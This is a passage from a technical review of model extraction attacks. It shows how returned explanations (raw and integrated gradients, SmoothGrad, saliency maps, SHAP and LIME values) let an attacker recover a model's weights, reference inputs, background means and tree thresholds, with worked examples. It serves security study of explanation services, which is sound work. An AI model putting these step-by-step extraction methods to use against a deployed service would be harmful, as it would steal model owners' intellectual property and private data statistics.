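They then keep only the slopes more than half as large as the strongest slope of the same sign, and divide each by that strongest slope. The copy learns to match the direction of the resulting gradient. The division deals with the scale problem that Quan and colleagues ran into, because it makes a uniformly tiny gradient look the same as a large one.

Zhao and colleagues copied a ResNet-34 that recognises 200 species of birds. With 20,000 real images, their copy was 61.2% accurate and agreed with the target on 67.5% of test images. The next best attack reached 56.4% accuracy and 58.4% agreement with the same number of images. It needed at least 20,000 images to match the accuracy that Zhao and colleagues' attack reached with 10,000.

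This comparison uses the same number of images but different numbers of queries. At 170 queries per image, estimating the slopes for 20,000 images takes about 3.4 million queries. A service that returned gradients would supply them in 20,000 queries. The attacker could average each returned gradient over the same patches without more queries, which would help because Zhao and colleagues find pixel-level gradients too noisy to imitate well. Their results therefore suggest that released gradients would help against a target of this size, but Zhao and colleagues used none, so the saving is an extrapolation.

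Generators have more trouble with large images. Zhao and colleagues tested the attack by Truong and colleagues on a bird classifier. It took about 4.1 million queries, and the copy reached 48.8% accuracy. Training collapsed in two of ten runs, which would force an attacker to start again and pay for new queries. Exact gradients might make such an attack cheaper, but the image experiments in *MEGEX* used only small pictures.

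The survey by Oksuz and colleagues, which covers work up to August 2026, lists 13 studies that use explanations for model extraction. None reports targeting a vision transformer or a language model, although transformers are now standard in language models and common in image recognition. Ma and colleagues did target a graph transformer, and found that explanations generally helped less against it than against other graph networks.

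The survey's image studies extend only to CIFAR-100. In one, Yan and colleagues trained a copy to reproduce both the predictions and the explanations of its target. This raised accuracy by up to 1.25 points on MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100 compared with training on predictions alone. Oksuz and colleagues consider this a cleaner comparison than most because the attacks with and without explanations share one design. Many other studies also change the copy's architecture, the attacker's data or the way of choosing queries when they add explanations, so their gains can't be credited to the explanations alone.

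## Integrated, smoothed and displayed gradients

The attacks on ReLU networks work best with the raw input gradient, but real services usually process the gradient before returning it. For example, Google's Vertex Explainable AI, which will shut down in March 2027, can return integrated gradients, smooth them with SmoothGrad and draw the result as a picture. The amount that such processing hides from an attacker ranges from very little to a great deal.

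### Integrated gradients of a linear model

To explain the output at x, integrated gradients follows a straight path from a reference input x′ to x and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each average derivative by the distance that feature has moved:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i on the path from x′ to x)

The contributions of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′).

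In a linear model, the derivative is w_i everywhere, so IG_i(x) = w_i(x_i − x′_i). An attacker who knows the reference input can divide by x_i − x′_i and get all the weights from one query. An attacker who doesn't know it needs two queries, x and z, that differ in every feature. Subtracting one answer from the other cancels the reference input:

w_i = (IG_i(x) − IG_i(z)) / (x_i − z_i)

x′_i = x_i − IG_i(x)/w_i

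The earlier credit model has weights of −0.5 on income, 0.8 on debts and 1.2 on missed payments. Suppose the lender explains the log-odds by comparing the applicant with an average applicant whose details it keeps secret.

| | Income | Debts | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Contributions returned | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Second query | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Contributions returned | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
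| Recovered weight | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Recovered reference input | 5 | 3 | 0.5 |

If a weight is zero, the attacker can't recover the reference value for that feature, but the copy doesn't need it.

One query is still enough if the lender explains the probability instead, as long as the attacker knows x′. All the derivatives at a point share the factor p(1 − p), so dividing each contribution by x_i − x′_i gives the weights multiplied by one unknown number c. Suppose x′ is zero in every feature. For the first applicant, the service returns p = 0.2 and contributions of −0.248, 0.198 and 0.149, which add up to 0.099. The probability at x′ is therefore 0.2 − 0.099 = 0.101. The two log-odds are −1.386 and −2.186, a difference of 0.8, so c = 0.099/0.8 = 0.124. Dividing the income contribution, −0.248, by the applicant's income value, 4, and then by c gives the weight on income, −0.5.

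### Getting the gradient back from a ReLU network

A ReLU network without biases behaves almost as simply if the reference input is zero, which for images usually means black. Every point on the path is then x multiplied by a number t between 0 and 1. Multiplying the input by t multiplies every hidden unit's sum by t, in every layer, so no unit switches on the way. The whole path lies in one cell, where the gradient is constant:

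IG_i(x) = x_i × (∂f/∂x_i at x)

The attacker divides by x_i to recover the raw gradient. The attack on two-layer networks by Milli and colleagues works unchanged, because it already assumes a network without biases and its randomly drawn points have no features equal to zero. For 100 hidden units, it would still take about 5,200 queries.

With biases, units can switch along the path, and dividing by x_i gives only an average of the gradients in several cells. A second query on the same path fixes this. Let y be a point between x′ and x. The path to y is the first part of the path to x, so subtracting IG_i(y) from IG_i(x) removes everything that happened before y:

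(IG_i(x) − IG_i(y)) / (x_i − y_i) = average of ∂f/∂x_i between y and x

If no unit switches between y and x, this is the exact gradient at x.

Take a network with two features and a reference input of zero:

f(x) = 2 max(x₁ + x₂ − 3, 0) − max(x₁ − 1, 0)

At (4, 2), both units are on and the gradient is (1, 2). On the path from zero, the first unit turns on halfway along and the second a quarter of the way along. The average derivatives are 2 × 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.25 and 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the service returns contributions of 4 × 0.25 = 1 and 2 × 1 = 2. Dividing these by the feature values gives (0.25, 1) instead of the gradient at (4, 2).

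The attacker now queries (3, 1.5), three quarters of the way along the path, and gets contributions of 0 and 1. The contributions differ by (1, 1) and the inputs by (1, 0.5), so dividing gives (1, 2), the correct gradient. If the attacker had chosen (1, 0.5) instead, the first unit would have switched between the two points, and the result would have been (0.33, 1.33).

In *ReLUニューラルネットワークにおけるIntegrated GradientのVanilla Gradientへの帰着* (2021), 三浦 (Takayuki Miura, the first author of *MEGEX*), 権 and 長谷川 proved both results for a reference input of zero. "Vanilla gradient" means the raw gradient. If the network has biases, each gradient takes two queries instead of one, so the two-layer search would take about 10,400 queries.

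Both methods fail for a feature that equals its reference value, because its contribution is zero whatever its derivative. With a black reference image, for example, neither method can recover the derivatives for black pixels. An attacker who chooses the inputs can brighten those pixels, but dividing by a small x_i − y_i magnifies rounding errors. If the service rounds contributions to five decimals and x_i − y_i is 0.01, the recovered derivative can be wrong by 0.001.

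Google Cloud also offers a maximally blurred copy of the image as the reference input, which then depends on the query. If blurring turns the whole image into its average colour, every image on the path has the same average and therefore the same reference input, so the two-point method still works. The one-query method for networks without biases fails because the path no longer starts at zero and may cross borders.

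### The effect of a finite number of steps

Services approximate the average by computing the gradient at m equally spaced points on the path, the last of which is x. Google Cloud allows 1 to 100 steps and suggests starting with 50.

If a customer can set the number of steps, m, to 1, the average contains only the gradient at x, so the service returns x_i − x′_i times the raw derivative. Integrated gradients then protect the model no better than raw gradients do, whatever kind of model the service runs.

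Miura and colleagues give a method that works for any larger m, provided the attacker can choose m. The attacker requests integrated gradients at x with m steps, then at the point (m − 1)/m of the way along the path to x with m − 1 steps. The second query uses the same points as the first, except for x, with the same weights. Subtracting the second answer from the first therefore leaves only the derivative at x, multiplied by x_i/m. The method doesn't require a ReLU network or a stretch of the path where no units switch on or off.

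In the example, if a unit counts as off when its sum is exactly zero, four steps at (4, 2) and three steps at (3, 1.5) happen to give the same contributions as the exact averages. The attacker again recovers (1, 2).

A service that always uses four steps returns (0.75, 1.5) at (3, 1.5). The attacker's calculation then gives (0.25, 1), the same average as the first query. The second query adds nothing because moving from (4, 2) to (3, 1.5) shifted all four points slightly without taking any of them across a border.

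To learn about the gradient at x, the attacker needs a stretch that covers many steps, but a unit is then more likely to switch within it. Using a fixed number of steps doesn't hide the borders where units switch. When only the last of the m points crosses a unit's border, IG_i/(x_i − x′_i) jumps by 1/m of that unit's contribution to the gradient. An attacker could search for these jumps if the service returned enough digits, though Miura and colleagues did not test this.

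The tests of the other methods used 10,000 MNIST images and the raw score of the correct class. The error measure was the distance between the recovered gradient and the true one after both were rescaled to length 1. This distance is 0 for a perfect match, about 1.41 for two random directions and 2 for opposite ones. Without any conversion, the distance between the integrated gradient and the true gradient averaged 1.24 to 1.68, depending on the network.

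| Network | No biases, one query | Biases, 50 and 49 steps | Biases, 50 steps both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.0000004 | 0.0002 | 0.025 |
| LeNet, four layers | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18 | not tested | 1.20 | 1.39 |

A distance of 0.84 corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees, although the paper describes the recovery as accurate for both smaller networks. The fixed number of steps can explain the error. The second input was 2% smaller than the first, a difference of exactly one step out of 50. At that spacing, the error from the finite sum can be as large as a switching unit's whole contribution to the gradient.

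Miura and colleagues attribute the problem with ResNet-18 to a loss of numerical precision. They plotted the size of the gradient along the path and found that it was about ten billion times smaller at x than around the tenth of the 50 points. The usual single-precision format keeps only about seven significant digits, so the gradient at x is lost when the gradients are added up, and the attacker can't recover it by subtraction. More digits would solve the problem, but a service has no reason to provide them because users don't need ten digits to read an explanation.

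An attacker who only wants to fit a copy can skip the conversion. They can compute the copy's integrated gradients, with the same reference input and number of steps, and train the copy so that these match the target's. This takes more computing time but no extra queries.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input N times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (∇f(x + z₁) + … + ∇f(x + z_N)) / N

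Each z contains one normally distributed number per feature, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For a linear model, every gradient in the average is w, so the average is also w and smoothing does not hide it.

In the two-layer network of Milli and colleagues, unit i contributes w_i A_i to the gradient when it is on. At a noisy copy of x, its sum is A_i·x + A_i·z. Since A_i has length 1, A_i·z is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the unit is on with probability Φ(A_i·x/σ), where Φ(u) is the chance that a standard normal number is below u. The expected answer is therefore

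w₁A₁ Φ(A₁·x/σ) + … + w_h A_h Φ(A_h·x/σ)

The raw gradient jumps at a border, but the smoothed gradient changes gradually over a distance of a few σ. The smoothed gradient includes half of the unit's contribution at the border, 84% at a distance of σ on the side where the unit is on, and 2% at a distance of 2σ on the side where it is off.

This breaks the binary search, which relies on gradients being equal at any two points in the same cell. The answers now differ even within a cell, and with a small N they also vary randomly. With N = 10, the fraction of a unit's contribution that appears in the answer at its border has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

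Smoothed gradients still contain this information, however. An attacker who knows σ can fit the weights to the formula above. If the service keeps σ fixed and accepts inputs of any size, the attacker can also undo the smoothing by scaling up the input. In a network without biases, the gradient at 100x is the same as at x, but 100x is 100 times further from every border, so noise is much less likely to switch a unit. This fails if σ grows with the input, as it does when σ is set to 10 to 20% of the range of the input's values, which Smilkov and colleagues recommend. Maximum pixel brightness also limits how far an image can be scaled.

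Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between raw and smoothed gradients when fitting copies of image classifiers. They averaged gradients over N = 10 noisy samples and chose the noise level σ by comparing saliency maps by eye. They set σ to 1,000 times the standard deviation of the images on MNIST and to one standard deviation on CIFAR-10, where no value gave a sharp map.

The MNIST setting is hard to make sense of because, with pixel values from 0 to 1, it means noise with a standard deviation of about 310. Smilkov and colleagues preferred about 70% of the data's spread, which is at most 0.7 on this scale. With noise this strong, each unit in a two-layer network without biases would be on in about 49 to 51% of the noisy copies of any image, so the expected answer would be nearly the same for every query. A model trained on such answers should do worse than one trained on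 raw gradients. The CIFAR-10 result, with noise about as large as the variation in the images themselves, is better evidence that smoothing does little to hinder the attacker.

### Processed gradients in data-free attacks

The attack in *MEGEX*, which uses returned gradients to train a generator of queries, is more sensitive to how those gradients are processed. The paper's 2022 version also tests SmoothGrad, with noise σ at 10% of the input's range and N = 1, 10 or 25 samples, and integrated gradients with 50 steps.

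On CIFAR-10, raw gradients worked about as well as full access to the target's gradients. With SmoothGrad, the copy reached about 60% accuracy for N = 25 and about 40% for N = 1 or 10, and integrated gradients also gave about 40%. The attack without explanations reached 80.6% with the same budget, so an attacker given smoothed gradients on CIFAR-10 would do better to ignore them and estimate the gradient from scores.

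On Fashion-MNIST, SmoothGrad worked about as well as raw gradients, but integrated gradients did not. On SVHN, every method, including an untrained generator, gave similar results, so the SVHN results can't show whether the explanations helped.

Oksuz and colleagues report a similar pattern for the 2024 version, in which processed gradients were useful on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN but less effective on CIFAR-10.

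These results don't necessarily contradict those of Milli and colleagues. The generator learns from the difference between the target's gradient and the copy's. The 2022 attack subtracts the copy's raw gradient from the target's smoothed one, so a difference remains even when the two models are identical. The generator therefore learns partly to find inputs where smoothing changes the gradient, as well as inputs where the models disagree. Smoothing the copy's gradient in the same way might recover some of the lost accuracy.

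The test of integrated gradients has a more serious problem. The attack queries x and (1 + α)x, with α = 0.00000001, and divides the difference between the two integrated gradients by α. The *MEGEX* paper presents the result as the raw gradient, but its formula leaves out the division by x_i. Both integrated gradients are computed with 50 steps. Such a small change in x moves almost none of the 50 points across a border between the network's linear regions, so for the raw scores of a ReLU network the formula just returns the original integrated gradient.

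Rounding may have caused further errors. In single precision, PyTorch's default, multiplying a number by 1.00000001 leaves it unchanged, so the two queries would have been identical. The paper doesn't say which precision the experiment used. It attributes the failure to the small cells of deep networks. These may have contributed, but the experiment is weak evidence that integrated gradients protect a model.

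Adding small deliberate errors to the explanations may not protect a model either. Oksuz and colleagues describe a defence by Yan and colleagues that slightly perturbs each explanation. Against another data-free attack, the defence changed the accuracy of the copied models by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10.

### What a displayed map leaves out

Milli and colleagues warn that a company offering standard saliency maps would effectively give away its model. Their experiments, however, used signed numerical values, and a map made for people to look at often contains much less information. A linear model shows what each drawing step removes.

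**Absolute values** remove the signs. For the credit model, the customer sees (0.5, 0.8, 1.2) and can't tell which features raise the risk. The customer can recover the signs from a few scores. The score at zero gives the constant b. The customer then queries an income of $96,000, debts of $30,000 and one missed payment, or (9.6, 3, 1). The features contribute 4.8, 2.4 and 1.2 to the log-odds, each with an unknown sign, and every combination of signs gives a different total. The log-odds minus b equal −1.2, so the sign for income must be negative and the other two positive.

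For an MNIST model with 784 weights, a score accurate to 50 binary digits can determine the signs of at most about 50 weights, so the attacker needs at least 16 extra queries. That is still far fewer than the 785 scores needed without a map.

**Rescaling** usually divides the map by its largest value, which turns the credit model's weights into (−0.42, 0.67, 1). As with a gradient rescaled to unit length, the scores at two suitable points are enough to recover the scale and the constant.

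For other models, the scale can change from one query to the next, which would break any attack that subtracts gradients. Integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′), so an attacker who has the scores at x and x′ can recover the scale. In a ReLU network without biases, f(x) equals the dot product of the gradient and x, so one score is enough to recover the scale of a raw gradient. Neither method works if the service has also removed the signs.

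**Combining colour channels** leaves one number per pixel instead of three. For a linear model of 224 by 224 colour images, a map of summed gradients reveals 50,176 sums and leaves 100,352 weights undetermined. Querying more images for their maps doesn't help, because the gradient is the same for every image. The attacker has to get the rest from about 100,000 scores, so the map avoids only a third of the queries.

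Summing integrated gradients across colour channels hides far less. The attacker can recover every weight by querying three images, one for each colour, in which only that colour's values differ from the reference input, so the other two colours contribute nothing to the sum. The version by Simonyan and colleagues keeps only the largest absolute value of the three channels, so it reveals neither the sign nor the colour of the weight it displays.

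**Drawing the saliency map as a picture** reduces its precision. With 256 levels of brightness, the absolute weights of the credit model become 106, 170 and 255. Each rescaled weight is then accurate to about 0.2% of the largest one, and the smallest weights round to zero. These errors also make the signs harder to recover, because an error in a large contribution can hide a small one. Each score might then determine only seven or eight signs, so the MNIST model would require about 100 extra queries.

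Google's default pictures leave out more information. They outline important regions instead of showing individual pixels, and highlight only positive contributions, according to Google Cloud. They also exclude contributions below the 62nd percentile or above the 99.9th, according to Google Cloud's programming reference page *Class ExplanationMetadata.InputMetadata.Visualization (1.48.0)*.

An attacker can get around the percentile limits by changing a few pixels at a time and leaving the rest at their reference values. The restriction to positive contributions is harder to avoid. With a black reference image, no pixel can go below its reference value, so a pixel with a negative weight for a class never appears in that class's map. In a two-class model, the attacker can find these pixels by querying an image that the model puts in the other class, because the signs are reversed for that class.

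According to Google Cloud, Google's XRAI method spreads integrated gradients over whole regions of the image. Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* recommends XRAI for natural images because it gives a better high-level summary, such as showing that the shape of a dog's face mattered. For pixel-level detail, the guide recommends integrated gradients, which also give an attacker more information than XRAI does.

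## SHAP values and additive models

SHAP uses a set of background data, such as a few hundred past applicants, whereas integrated gradients usually uses a single reference input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, building on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. SHAP values make linear and additive models very easy to copy, but they help much less with copying models in which features interact.

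### The Shapley value of a feature

SHAP starts with every feature taking its values from the background data, then switches the features one at a time to the values in the customer's query. A feature's SHAP value, φ_i, is the change in the model's average output when that feature switches, averaged over all possible switching orders.

Suppose a lender computes a risk score from debts x₁, in units of $10,000, and missed payments x₂:

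f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

The background data are two past applicants, (1, 0) and (3, 2), and a customer queries (4, 1).

| Features switched | Points evaluated | Outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) and (3, 2) | 2 and 14 | 8 |
| Debts | (4, 0) and (4, 2) | 8 and 18 | 13 |
| Missed payments | (1, 1) and (3, 1) | 4 and 10 | 7 |
| Both | (4, 1) | 13 | 13 |

If debts switch first, the average rises from 8 to 13. If they switch second, it rises from 7 to 13. The SHAP value of debts is therefore (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5. Missed payments change the average by −1 or 0, so their SHAP value is −0.5.

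With d features, the formula is a sum over every set S of features that leaves out feature i:

φ_i = sum of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S with i) − v(S))

Here v(S) is the average output after the features in S have switched, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features switch before feature i.

The SHAP values always add up to the score minus the base value, which is the average output over the background data. Here they add up to 13 − 8 = 5, so a customer who also gets the score can work out the base value.

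The calculation above is interventional SHAP, which combines the customer's values with background values even if the combination is unrealistic. Observational SHAP averages only over background examples that match the features already switched. Suppose the lender's model were 2x₁ and the customer queried (3, 0). Interventional SHAP gives missed payments a value of zero, because the model ignores them. But the only background applicant with no missed payments has debts of 1. Under observational SHAP, switching missed payments first therefore lowers the average output from 4 to 2, and switching them second changes nothing, so their SHAP value is −1. An attacker could wrongly conclude that the model uses missed payments.

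Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational average, but their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, estimates an interventional one, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The most widely used software also computes the interventional version, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026).

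### Linear models: two queries

In a linear model, switching feature i changes the average output by w_i(x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is the feature's mean in the background data. The change is the same whichever features switched earlier, so

φ_i = w_i(x_i − μ_i)

This is the formula for integrated gradients with the background mean as the reference input, so the same two-query method recovers the weights and the background means. Suppose a model estimates house prices, in thousands of dollars, as 3 times the floor area in square metres, minus 2 times the age in years, plus 50.

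| | Floor area | Age | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query | 100 | 10 | 330 |
| SHAP values returned | 60 | 40 | |
| Second query | 60 | 40 | 150 |
| SHAP values returned | −60 | −20 | |
| Recovered weight | 3 | −2 | |
| Recovered background mean | 80 | 30 | |

The constant is 330 − 3 × 100 + 2 × 10 = 50. The attacker also learns the average size and age of the houses in the owner's background data. Scores and gradients don't reveal these averages.

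Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models gives the base value as the model's constant b. This is correct only if the products w_iμ_i sum to zero. Here the base value is 230, so an attacker who used it as the constant would overestimate every price by $180,000.

The two-query method can fail with observational SHAP. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, work through the model x₁ + x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The observational value of the first feature is

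φ₁ = (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂

If ρ = 0.8, this is 1.4x₁ − 0.4x₂, so an attacker who changed only x₁ would estimate its weight as 1.4 instead of 1. An attacker who knew the correlation could recover both weights correctly, because the two SHAP values at almost any point give two linear equations for them.

### Additive models: every curve at once

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

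f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

Each curve can have any shape but depends on only one feature. Organisations use additive models when people need to inspect the model, since they can plot each curve separately.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that SHAP recovers these curves:

φ_i(x) = f_i(x_i) − (average of f_i over the background data)

This holds for interventional SHAP however strongly the features depend on one another, but for observational SHAP only if the features are independent. The interventional result follows as in the linear case, because switching feature i affects only its own term. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) had already noted that the SHAP values of an additive model are the values of its individual functions.

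Suppose a target has two features and a base value of 10. One query returns SHAP values of 3 and −1, and another returns −2 and 4. Both outputs are 12. The attacker can predict the output for two inputs they never queried. Combining the first feature of the first query with the second feature of the second gives 10 + 3 + 4 = 17, and the opposite combination gives 10 − 2 − 1 = 7.

With n queries that change every feature, an attacker gets n points on each of the d curves, which determine the output for all nᵈ combinations of the queried values. An attacker with only scores has to find one overall constant and n − 1 differences along each curve, which takes d(n − 1) + 1 queries. For 20 features and 50 points per curve, that is 981 score queries instead of 50 SHAP queries. SHAP values reduce the number of queries by a factor close to d, as gradients do for a linear model.

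The attacker has to guess the curve's shape between the queried points. Recovery is exact if every feature has only a few possible values, or if the curves have a known form with few parameters.

In additive models, SHAP values also reveal how a feature affects the output where the gradient is zero. The logistic models that Amazon's service built from binned features have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but their log-odds are additive. If the service explained the log-odds, SHAP values would show how the weights of a feature's bins differ, and each new query could narrow down the position of a bin edge in every feature at once. If the service explained the probability instead, the theorem would no longer apply, because the sigmoid makes the output non-additive.

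Bordt and von Luxburg tested the result with the default version of Kernel SHAP. They trained an additive model on a census-based travel data set and computed SHAP values for its raw sum instead of its probability. For a feature whose curve was a series of steps, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the curve.

### Sampling error

Exact SHAP values require the average output for all 2ᵈ sets of features. Kernel SHAP evaluates only some of these sets and uses a weighted linear regression to fit

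v(S) ≈ base value + the SHAP values of the features in S

For an additive model with a fixed background sample, this equation holds exactly for every set. An unpenalized regression therefore gives the exact SHAP values from any selection with enough sets to determine them.

The choice of background sample still affects the SHAP values, but if the service uses the same sample for every query, an unrepresentative one only shifts each curve by a constant. These shifts cancel when the attacker subtracts one SHAP value from another on the same curve, and the base value offsets them in the copy's predictions.

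If the service draws a new sample for each query, the shifts no longer cancel. Suppose the floor areas in the house example have a standard deviation of 30 square metres and each sample contains 100 houses. The sample mean then has a standard deviation of 3 square metres, so each SHAP value for floor area has an error of about 9. The weight recovered from the two queries would have an error of about 0.32, or 11%. With only two features, an attacker would do better to make three score queries, which give the exact answer.

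For models with interactions, the regression no longer fits exactly, so the values also depend on which sets Kernel SHAP evaluates. Bordt and von Luxburg studied errors from the background data with a checkerboard function, whose output depends only on an interaction of several features. With too few samples, the estimates contained simpler effects that the function doesn't have. More samples removed these effects for a three-feature interaction, but estimating a seven-feature interaction precisely would have required a prohibitive number.

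For neural networks, a service is likely to return estimated SHAP values because, according to *Verified SHAP* (2026), exact values take too much computation to be practical. If the service draws new samples for each query, an attacker can repeat the query and average the answers, though each extra decimal digit of precision takes about 100 times as many repetitions. Repeating the query doesn't help if the service reuses its random choices.

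### Interactions

SHAP divides an interaction equally among the features involved, so a feature's SHAP value can combine its own effect with shares of many interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg note that different functions can therefore have the same SHAP values.

Kumar and colleagues give an extreme example, the product of all the features:

f(x) = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_d

They assume that the features are independent and have mean zero. If even one feature still takes its values from the background data, the average output is zero, so only the last switch in each order changes it. Each feature is last in 1/d of the orders, so every SHAP value equals f(x)/d.

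At x = (10, 1, 0.1), for example, the output is 1 and all three SHAP values are 1/3. The input gradient at the same point is (0.1, 1, 10). An attacker who already knows the output learns nothing more from the SHAP values at that point. Equal values at many points, however, would suggest that the features act only in combination.

SHAP values are linear in the model, so an attacker who knows the background data gets d linear equations about the target from each query. For an additive model, these equations describe d different curves, whereas for the product they are all the same equation.

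Most models fall somewhere in between. With two features and interventional SHAP, the slope of φ₁ as x₁ changes is

½ × (slope of f at (x₁, x₂)) + ½ × (average slope of f at x₁ with background values of x₂)

With more features, the slope is a weighted average over many such mixtures of the query and the background data. In the lender's model, the slope of f with respect to debts is 2 + x₂. For an applicant with three missed payments, this slope is 5, while its average over the background data is 3, so φ₁ rises by 4 for each extra $10,000 of debt. An attacker who treated the slope of φ₁ as the gradient would get 4 instead of 5.

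The missing 1 appears in the SHAP value of missed payments, which reveals the interaction. If two features don't interact, changing one leaves the other's SHAP value unchanged. An attacker can therefore look for interactions between all pairs by changing one feature at a time, which takes d + 1 SHAP queries, or 21 for 20 features. Testing every pair directly with scores takes 211 queries. The attacker could still miss an interaction if a SHAP value stays the same by coincidence or if sampling noise hides a weak effect.

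A service that also returned SHAP interaction values would reveal more. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that these values recover the individual terms of models that combine at most two features at a time. One query would then give a point on each single-feature curve and each two-feature function.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a single explanation can be useless for judging how a model behaves near an input. They consider a user who has to choose between two possibilities, such as whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The user sees only the explanation at one point. The theorem covers any method that satisfies two conditions:

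- The contributions add up to the output minus its average over the background data.
- If the model is additive, each feature's contribution depends only on its own curve.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both. The set of possible models must also include many piecewise linear functions, and some background data must lie outside the neighbourhood. By the theorem, no test can then do better than guessing in the worst case. A test that detects every falling model with probability p also mistakes some rising model for a falling one with probability at least p.

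The proof changes the model far from the input, which shifts the average output without affecting its behaviour nearby. Suppose the background data for a one-feature model are the points 0 and 3, and the user queries x = 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B falls linearly from 2 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 1.5, then rises linearly to 1 at x = 3. Both models return 1 at the queried point and average 1.5 over the background data, so both have a SHAP value of −0.5. However, a small increase in x from 1 raises the output of A and lowers that of B.

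The gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, so it distinguishes them. In experiments with trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on almost all tasks. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks.

This doesn't protect a model from extraction, because an attacker can choose many inputs and compare the results. In the example, one more query at x = 1.1 returns 1.1 from A and 0.9 from B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user can answer, with repeated evaluations, the kind of question they can't answer from a single explanation. To check whether small changes to ten features affect the output of a model with limited slope, a user needs roughly 20,000 evaluations for a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms. But those evaluations return scores,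 so the result doesn't show that SHAP values make extraction easier.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that an explanation method meets certain requirements and prove what a user can't infer from it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, summarise the theorem as showing that no explanation method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a result of that kind for rankings of strongly correlated features, but it doesn't address whether an attacker can recover a model.

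### ReLU networks and tree ensembles

There appears to be no published attack that recovers a ReLU network or a general ensemble of decision trees exactly from SHAP values. (Ensembles in which each tree uses only one feature are additive, so the theorem of Bordt and von Luxburg covers them.)

For ReLU networks, the obstacle is that SHAP values don't follow the network's cells. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, show this with the function max(x₁ − x₂, 0). If both features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the SHAP value of the first is

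φ₁ = x₁²/4 − (1 − x₂)²/4 + max(x₁ − x₂, 0)/2 − 1/12

At (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8), the output and the gradient are both zero, but φ₁ is −0.083 at the first point and −0.003 at the second. Milli and colleagues' binary search relies on the gradient being constant within a cell, so it can't use SHAP values instead.

Bends are easier for an attacker to find in the score f(x) than in the SHAP values. The score enters each SHAP value with a weight of only 1/d, so a bend in the score appears there at 1/d of its original size. With a finite background sample, the SHAP values also bend wherever a mixture of the query and a background example crosses a border, and these extra bends do not appear in the score.

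Decision trees look more vulnerable. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether debts exceed $20,000, and its output is constant between the thresholds. *Cutpurse* (2026) points out that a single SHAP value doesn't show where in a feature's range the decision changes, but an attacker can look for jumps across several queries. Filom and colleagues prove that a tree's interventional SHAP values are constant within each box of the grid formed by extending all its thresholds across the whole input space.

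These extended thresholds can reveal parts of the tree that can't be found from the score alone at the same inputs. Suppose a tree returns 10 if x₁ > 2 and x₂ > 1, and zero otherwise. At x₁ = 0 the score is zero for every x₂, so it doesn't reveal the threshold on x₂. If half the background examples have x₁ > 2, the SHAP value of x₂ jumps by 2.5 as x₂ passes 1. An attacker could therefore find this threshold without first finding the branch that uses it. To copy the full tree, the attacker would still have to work out which thresholds belong together and what each branch returns. Existing attacks on trees instead use predictions (Tramèr and colleagues) or hardware side channels (*TrEEStealer*, 2026).

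Path-dependent TreeSHAP, one version of SHAP for trees, also depends on how the owner built the model. It uses the share of training examples that went down each branch instead of separate background data. Filom and colleagues constructed two trees that compute exactly the same function but split on features in a different order. The top-ranked feature differed between the two trees on at least 27% of the data. Scores, gradients and interventional SHAP values with the same background data would be identical for both trees. Path-dependent values could therefore reveal details of the owner's tree that an exact copy of the function would not contain.

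## LIME and SHAP as guides for tabular attacks

An attacker can also use an explanation just to decide what to query next. Two papers have tested this with SHAP and LIME on tabular data (tables with one row per example and one column per feature). The first credits explanations with making the attack efficient, but the second produced equally good copies of the model without requesting any explanations.

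### How LIME explains a prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which randomly alters the input many times, runs the model on each altered version, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. LIME alters a text by deleting words and a photograph by greying out patches.

For tables, the default software works with ranges of values. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the steps:

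1. Split each feature into four bins at the quartiles of some background data, so that each bin holds a quarter of the examples.
2. Create 5,000 artificial inputs. For each feature, pick one of the four bins at random and draw a value from it.
3. Get the model's output for every artificial input, and record for each feature whether its value is in the same bin as the customer's (1) or not (0).
4. Fit a weighted linear model that predicts the outputs from these ones and zeros.

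Each coefficient therefore belongs to a range. A customer might read that having debts between $15,000 and $30,000 lowers the risk score by 2.4.

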